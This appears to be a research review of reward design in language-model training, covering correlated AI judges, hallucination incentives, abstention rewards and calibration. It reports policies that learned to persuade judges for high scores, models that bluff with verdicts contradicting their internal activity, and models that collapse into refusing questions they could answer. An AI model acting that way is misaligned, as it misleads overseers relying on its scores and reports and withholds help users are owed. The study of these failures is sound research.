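Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, from 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

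Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. The average correlation was 0.39 between model families and about 0.44 within them, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People vary more, and ten human labels amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. On the RewardBench pairs, the nine models again amounted to about two independent votes. If the three models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel were as similar as Kohli's judges, they would amount to about 1.7 votes. The correlation may be different for grading long answers, since Kohli tested only choices between a few fixed options.

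When judges share weaknesses, a bad policy can look excellent. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores. The study used a standard from a different model family to avoid bias. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. The two kinds agreed with the standard to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers, but had very different effects when used to train policies.

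With the judges that scored immediately, the training reward rose while the standard judge's score eventually fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, but Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned to persuade the judge to give high scores instead of doing what the user asked. The standard judge scored these answers highly even though its instructions included a rule against them.

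It also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of its comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The score placed this small model above much stronger ones, including OpenAI's o4-mini. A high win rate from an AI judge is therefore poor evidence of quality if the policy was trained against a similar judge.

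Wang, Hao and colleagues found a milder example. Their policy trained on general instructions with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while the policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, however, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores to the style this policy had learned, though a two-point difference could also be chance.

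### What researchers should report

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends testing the policy every 20 training steps on tasks unlike those in training. Both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade each answer. Researchers then track the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. Changes in the gap are more informative than the size of the gap, because a judge that always scores slightly too high produces a constant gap.

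This would have exposed Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, but not the policies that fooled both judges in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments. People need to read some of the answers to catch those policies. Two judges applying the same faulty rubric would also miss its faults, but comparing answers without the rubric and reporting their length can reveal them.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it is to write those same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak judge it stopped improving at about the time that score did. But it measures progress towards the rubric, so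 it can't be used to detect a flawed rubric.

Gupta and Joshi add that a study should name the exact judge and its settings, separately identify the grader used for testing, and report results for several training runs and more than one model family. Results from more than one family matter here because nearly all the training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model. Whether a policy exploits a judge's bias depends partly on how the policy already writes, so a judge that seems safe with a Qwen policy may not be safe with another.

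## Why does rewarding correct answers encourage a model to guess?

A reward can encourage guessing even when the scorer is unbiased and never makes a mistake. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a false answer, so a model that is unsure loses nothing by guessing. A wrong guess that the model presents as fact is a *hallucination*.

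*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that pretraining leaves every base model with facts it will get wrong, and that the usual scoring then gives it no credit for answering "I don't know". The team published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

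Pretraining fits a model to the probabilities of ordinary text. The model learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling patterns recur constantly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the training text doesn't contain it, the model can only spread its probability over 365 dates, and any date it names has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this task are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

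error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration by comparing the probability that the model and the training distribution each give to the statements the model accepts. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

In the birthday example, every date has a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the judging task, so rejecting it gives an error rate of 1/2 on that task. Since the model accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the true error rate.

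To estimate how many facts are like this, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

The proof covers base models, so it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished assistant. The 20% estimate also assumes that the facts are random and unrelated. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, although its δ is large because it no longer matches its training text. Some errors also have causes other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Training can fix that kind of error by improving the model's method. But if a model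 has never seen a fact and can't look it up, the best it can do is abstain.

### Why a guess is never worse than silence

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Over 100 such questions, guessing scores an average of 30 points but also produces an average of 70 false answers. Guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever the model's confidence is above zero.

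A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the scorer sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. For the model that is 30% sure, a guess now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so it should abstain. For one that is 80% sure, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. Since GRPO normalises the scores within a group, the two schemes also produce the same updates.

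Suppose a policy in training attempts a question ten times. It is right three times, wrong five times and says "I don't know" twice.

| Answer | Advantage if wrong answers score 0 | Advantage if wrong answers score −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.53 | +1.20 |
| "I don't know" | −0.65 | +0.65 |
| Wrong | −0.65 | −0.98 |

Without the penalty, training discourages an honest "I don't know" as strongly as a false answer, while adding the penalty makes training encourage abstention on this question. A group of answers with equal scores gives GRPO no training signal, so the pressure to guess comes from questions the model sometimes answers correctly. That pressure may then spread to other questions.

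### Benchmarks and training rewards

Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize benchmarks. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is two points ahead on accuracy, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

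A short mathematical proof shows that scoring by accuracy favours models that guess. The claim that such scoring also causes models to guess depends on how developers behave. A benchmark score doesn't update a model's parameters, so it can influence the model only when developers use it to choose data, algorithms and the version they release.

To test this incentive, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four frontier models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut false answers from 44% to 14% of all questions but also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt explained the scoring and the score included the equivalent of a penalty of 1 for each false answer, the safeguard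 improved all four models' results.

The models also adapted poorly to higher penalties for wrong answers. With the equivalent of a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Kalai and colleagues still recommend stating the penalty in the prompt, because a model can't otherwise determine how cautious to be.

RLVR often trains models with the same rule, so a policy that fully maximised this reward would never abstain when it had any chance of being right. But real training stops short of the maximum, and Kalai and colleagues trained no models, so experiments are needed to measure how much such a reward reduces abstention in practice.

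### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used PPO to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 maths problems, then gave them unanswerable problems. One was adapted from a puzzle in which someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The adapted version left out the condition that the list starts with 1, so many answers were possible. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, although the prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

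After ordinary training, all four models refused unanswerable problems less often. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. But the models already guessed most of the time before training, when they refused at most about a fifth of the unanswerable questions, averaged over three tests.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. On their own test set, Qwen2.5-7B refused 73% of the problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 75%, compared with none. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still refused only 1%, and didn't learn to refuse reliably until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. With the 10% mixture, accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by no more than five points, but by up to ten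 on one small test.

Both runs used the same reward function, which rewarded refusing unanswerable problems, but ordinary training included no such problems. Whether the model learned to abstain therefore depended on the training data, which is evidence that reward design should not be treated separately from the choice of problems.

The habit of refusing also carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of these, up from 1%. However, recognising an impossible question is different from recognising a gap in one's own knowledge. All the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so the model may also have become too ready to refuse ordinary factual questions without the tests detecting it. The training data also contained errors. In a manual check of problems written by the same method, only about 87% were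 really unanswerable. Training on the others rewarded the model for giving up on problems it could have solved.

Training on factual questions can also strengthen particular false answers. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) followed six models from two families through training on two sets of knowledge questions. The training inadvertently rewarded some of the models' own hallucinations, and the models became much more likely to repeat them, especially on hard questions. The probability of abstaining on these false facts fell by 7.23% on average.

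### Do reasoning models hallucinate more than their predecessors?

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested twelve models on three benchmarks and found significantly more hallucination after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long written reasoning. The most common cause was a mistake in the reasoning. In other cases the reasoning was sound but the final answer was wrong.

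The rise isn't universal. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) grouped reasoning models by training recipe and compared each with a non-reasoning counterpart. Some reasoning models were trained first to imitate long worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning, while others had only one of these stages. The table gives the share of factual questions the models answered correctly in two comparisons of each kind.

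| Recipe | Comparison | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Imitation only | Llama-3.1-8B and a version distilled from R1 | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
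| | Llama-3.3-70B and a version distilled from R1 | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning improved on both tests, and most of the others got worse on at least one. Yao, Liu and colleagues noticed that models with only one of these stages often rephrased the same faulty reasoning instead of trying a new approach. Models trained only with reinforcement learning also tended to give answers that didn't match their reasoning. Starting with imitation seems to make the later reinforcement learning more stable.

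That explanation is plausible, but the comparisons don't rule out others. DeepSeek-R1 was also rewarded for general helpfulness, whereas developers who used only reinforcement learning mostly targeted mathematics and similar formal tasks. The two Qwen3-32B results come from a single model, so they show the effect of reasoning before answering rather than of training. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination because it counts "I don't know" as a failure, so a model that became more honest could score worse in this table.

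A reward that encourages guessing can't be the only cause of the drop in factual accuracy. The distilled models were trained without a reward of their own, and their factual accuracy still tended to fall.

OpenAI's reasoning models suggest that training a model to reason doesn't by itself determine how often it guesses. In 2024, *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, possibly because reasoning helped them notice what they didn't know. Yao, Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI later found more hallucination in o3 than in o1. A later reasoning model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half of SimpleQA's questions.

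### Frontier models in 2026

The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis is a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed the original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), to penalise wrong guesses. It has a precise definition of the hallucination rate:

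hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it does not answer correctly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions (0.88 × 46%).

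The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis, including one from an earlier page, with some that *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) took from the company's site in June. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives the more precise figure for Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model that was still unreleased in mid-November.

| Model | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
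|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | 28% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1 | 17% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.1 | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 4.2% |

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the older ones. A low rate also doesn't mean that a model knows much, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. Voss therefore describes Gemini 4 Carbon's rate as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. A model with that rate and at least that many correct answers can be wrong on at most about 2.3% of all questions.

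Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but it is not the most cautious model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is also the highest at 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. That is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. It still leads on net score because a wrong answer loses only one point, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

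The change in questions is unlikely to explain a spread as wide as 94% to 4.2%, and the spread shows that developers can change how often a model guesses. The argument about benchmarks also has limits, since these companies all compete on much the same leaderboards and their models still behave very differently. But we can't tell from these rates which reward, if any, made the difference. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 4 Carbon come from the same company and have rates of 88% and 4.2%, but successive models can also differ in size, pretraining data and later training examples.

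## Which rewards teach a model to say that it does not know?

In experiments on small open models, researchers can change the reward without changing the rest of the training. The simplest change is to give "I don't know" its own score. Other designs reward a model for accurately stating how sure it is, or for making no claim that a set of documents contradicts.

### Three-valued rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards for factual questions:

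binary reward: +1 for a right answer, −1 for anything else

three-valued reward: +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", −1 for a wrong answer

Suppose the model cannot answer a question, and its eight attempts are five wrong answers and three abstentions. Under the binary reward, all eight score −1, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal for GRPO. Under the three-valued reward, the average is −0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each abstention then gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong answer −0.77, so training makes abstaining more likely.

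Under the three-valued reward, an abstention scores above the group average as long as the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, even if some attempts are right. This is the 50% threshold that a penalty of one point implies.

The table gives averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered from memory.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
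| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This is strong evidence that the reward can determine whether a model abstains. The abstentions were also selective. Among the questions Llama still answered, accuracy rose from 38% to 60%, whereas random refusals would have left it unchanged. When the prompt included retrieved documents, the three-valued reward also raised Llama's share of right answers from 37.7% to 44.4%, while wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

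### When the model stops answering

The same reward can also fail completely. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. With the smallest of three batch sizes, the model soon answered "I don't know" to every question. All the rewards in every group were then zero, so learning stopped. With larger batches, accuracy still dropped early in training.

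They trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Among the groups that affect abstention, these are the most common early in training, and abstaining gets a positive advantage in each of them. This happens whenever abstaining earns a higher reward than a wrong answer, so tuning the three reward values doesn't remove the problem.

That explains why a model stops answering hard questions, but not why it also stops answering easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, point out that a model uses many of the same parameters to decide whether to answer different questions. If answering everything would lose points on average, learning to abstain on hard questions also makes the model more likely to abstain on easy ones.

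The KL penalty should prevent this, but it weakens when it is most needed. Let P be the probability that the model answers, v the log-odds of answering, and v₀ the log-odds before training. The push on v is

P × (1 − P) × [average score for answering − β × (v − v₀)]

The factor P × (1 − P) multiplies both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so neither does much to make a model that has nearly stopped answering start again. The KL penalty for never answering is also small. If the original model answered 88% of the time, the KL divergence of a model that never answers is −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. With a β of 0.01, this subtracts only 0.02 points per question.

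Che and colleagues tested the explanation on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of questions that it usually got right and questions that it usually got wrong. On 500 easy questions that were not in the training data, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000.

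A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast, but started again after more than 6,000 steps. Ordinary training may be less fragile, because the researchers designed the mixture so that answering would earn less reward than refusing, and they restricted the model's first token to a choice between the two. But the failure is easy to miss, because the average reward rises from below zero to zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress.

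GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. A penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers should make a model answer only when it is at least 82% sure. But suppose seven of its eight attempts are "I don't know". If the eighth is right, its advantage is +2.65, and if it is wrong, −2.65, whatever the penalty. In such groups every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, and training favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure. For this reason, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, left out the division when they trained image-reading models with heavier penalties for errors that people find hard to spot.

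Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* avoided the collapse because its training questions may have been easy enough to make answering worthwhile. Its penalty was already 1, so the division couldn't change the threshold. *KARL* used the same penalty, but its results varied with the batch size, so the outcome also depends on the training set-up.

*KARL* fixes the reward by making it depend on the whole group of attempts at a question. If at least one attempt is right, right answers earn +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a binary reward, which gives no signal in groups without a right answer and so can't push the model to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

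| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| New reward from the start | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Only binary in the first stage, then the new reward | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |
| Both stages as designed | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The fifth row shows a limit on any reward for abstaining. After a first stage with a purely binary reward, the model never wrote "I don't know", so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. The new reward also allows more guessing than the three-valued one, because a single right attempt makes it disfavor abstaining. If a model answers a question eight times with a 10% chance of being right each time, there is a 57% chance that at least one answer is right.

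### Rewards for stated confidence

Che and colleagues propose a different solution. During training, the model can't abstain and must always give an answer, along with an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Whoever deploys the model then sets a threshold and hides answers whose estimates fall below it. The threshold can differ between a quiz and a medical service.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already tested a reward for this. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

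reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q²

= 2pq − q²

= p² − (q − p)²

The last line is highest when q equals p, where the average reward is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

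Suppose the model's answer has a 30% chance of being correct. Stating 30% confidence earns an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% earns −0.27. The model could also give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, but that earns only 0. Without the separate term for correctness, this would be the best strategy, because its squared error is zero.

The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but it doesn't work here because it has no lower limit. When it is added to the correctness term, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score higher, at 0.

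Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
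|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy. The prompt contributed little to the improvement in calibration. Even with the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, the model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.34 on HotpotQA.

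On very hard questions, the reward gives little incentive to improve. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% raises the expected reward, p², by only 0.0003. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than confidence. With double weight, the same improvement raises the expected reward by about 0.01. When they trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, the share of questions on which it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose too. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so this doesn't test what the model would write. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts the Brier score from the correctness reward, and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

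### Checking claims against documents

All these rewards need an answer key, which a biography or a piece of advice doesn't have. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the key with documents from the web. For each response, a search picks out relevant passages and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model looks for contradictions:

reward = 1 if the passages contradict nothing in the response, otherwise 0

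They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. Unlike the usual binary reward, it gives "I don't know" a 1, because that answer contradicts nothing.

They trained Qwen3-8B on people's requests to chatbots, then tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model hadn't lost any knowledge.

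In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). A reward for the share of claims that the documents supported worked less well. The model learned to write vague but true statements, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The score with Binary RAR was 53.9.

This reward always gives "I don't know" the same score as a right answer, so it does not discourage unnecessary abstention. The KL penalty and early stopping have to do that instead. In one comparison, a KL coefficient of 0.001 let the policy drift into very short, uninformative responses, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this.

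### A sure payment against a checked one

Binary RAR also rewards false claims that the documents don't mention. Other rewards have the same weakness when they can check one kind of statement but give credit for another kind without checking it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when such rewards teach a model to bluff.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and judges whether it is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it must supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. If it answers CORRECT, tests can't confirm the verdict, because they may miss a bug. The payments are

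b for CORRECT, whether or not the function is correct

r for BUGGY with a working counterexample

0 for BUGGY without one

On a buggy function, CORRECT is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's success rate at finding counterexamples, so it earns pr on average. If GRPO only subtracts the group mean, the average advantages in a group that contains both are

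bluff: share of attempts in the group × (b − pr)

attempt: share of bluffs in the group × (pr − b)

All such groups push in the same direction on average. Honesty should therefore survive if pr/b is greater than 1.

Rewards for abstaining have the same structure. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. Adding λ to all three rewards doesn't change any advantage, and "I don't know" then always earns λ while a right answer earns 1 + λ. With b = λ and r = 1 + λ, the condition pr/b > 1 becomes p > λ / (1 + λ), the usual confidence threshold for answering. Here the honest attempt is an answer, and collapse means the model says "I don't know" when it does know.

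Bottman and Oblomkov tested this version on grade-school maths with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. The critical penalty was therefore 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. With four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

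### The dip, the race and the ceiling

Their 3-billion-parameter coding model had a success rate of 0.735. With b set to 0.3, an honest attempt breaks even when r is 0.3 / 0.735, or about 0.41. They trained the model for 100 steps at several values of r and tested it on equal numbers of buggy and correct programs.

| r | pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | All verdicts right |
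|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.510 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 69% |

The simple rule predicts the collapse in the second row. It doesn't predict what happened at 1.25, where the share of buggy programs called buggy fell to 0% by step 30 and began to recover only after step 60. The cause of this early dip is the other half of the training data. On correct programs, CORRECT is the right verdict, and training the model to give it there also makes it more likely on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add this pull to the condition:

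p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ

The success rate p̃ gives more weight to programs on which the model is still undecided between the two verdicts. The pull κ is strong while the model is also undecided on correct programs, and it weakens as those verdicts settle. For the coding model, p̃ was 0.67 and 1 + κ started at about 2. With r at 0.510, the left side is 1.14, which is below 1 + κ, so honesty falls at first. With r at 1.225, the left side is 2.74, which is above it, and honesty rose from the start. In a short run without correct programs, the dip disappeared, but by step 30 the model was calling every correct program buggy.

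Below the threshold, honesty can still come to earn the higher reward, because training also makes the model better at finding counterexamples. This requires p to rise enough while the model still makes attempts. At a ratio of 0.95, the coding model needed to raise p only from 73.5% to 77.3%, which was within its ability, since it reached 81% in the run at 1.25. But in the run at 0.95, it had stopped calling buggy programs buggy by step 20.

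Runs on logic puzzles show that a model can improve fast enough to make honesty the better-rewarded choice before it gives up on honest verdicts. The model had to say whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, and an unproved "yes" earned a guaranteed reward. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker gave more as the model improved. When the ratio of the average reward for honest verdicts to the guaranteed reward started at 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs with the checker, while it ended at 1% or less in all four with the lottery. With the checker, the model's success rate p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. When the ratio started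 at 0.80, honesty collapsed even with the checker.

This is unusually clean evidence that the content of a reward matters, not just its average size. It also shows that an estimate of p made before training can mislead a designer, because the reward changes p.

The last row of the table shows that too large a reward for honest verdicts also pushes models to call correct programs BUGGY. The researchers predicted from measurements made before training that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2 for both coding models they tested. At 2, both models judged correct programs about as well as before training, but at 3 they called about half of them buggy. The useful range is therefore narrow. The best run of the 3-billion-parameter model improved its overall accuracy by only about four points, and each setting was run only once.

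Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a generous reward and reducing it once p has risen. On the puzzles, a model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 stayed at least 89% honest after the ratio dropped to 0.95, whereas models that started at 0.95 had dipped to between 6% and 48%. As in *KARL*, the reward becomes stricter only after the model has learned to answer well.

When honesty collapsed on the puzzles, the models' internal activity still reflected which conclusions were true. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to this activity. The same classifier could still largely separate true conclusions from false ones in all ten collapsed models they tested, so the models had learned to give verdicts that contradicted their internal activity.

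### The price in coverage and accuracy

A model that abstains more also gives fewer right answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on medical exam questions, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a is the reward for abstaining, adding 1 to every score makes a wrong answer worth 0, abstaining worth b = 1 + a and a right answer worth r = 2, so pr/b is 2p / (1 + a). The table shows this ratio with p set to each model's accuracy before training, which was 46.8% for Granite-3.3-2B and 67.5% for Qwen3-4B.

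| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite: pr/b | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: pr/b | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.87 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 2.70 | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 1.25 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 1.80 | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 0.94 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 1.35 | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 0.72 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 1.04 | 48% / 10% / 41% |

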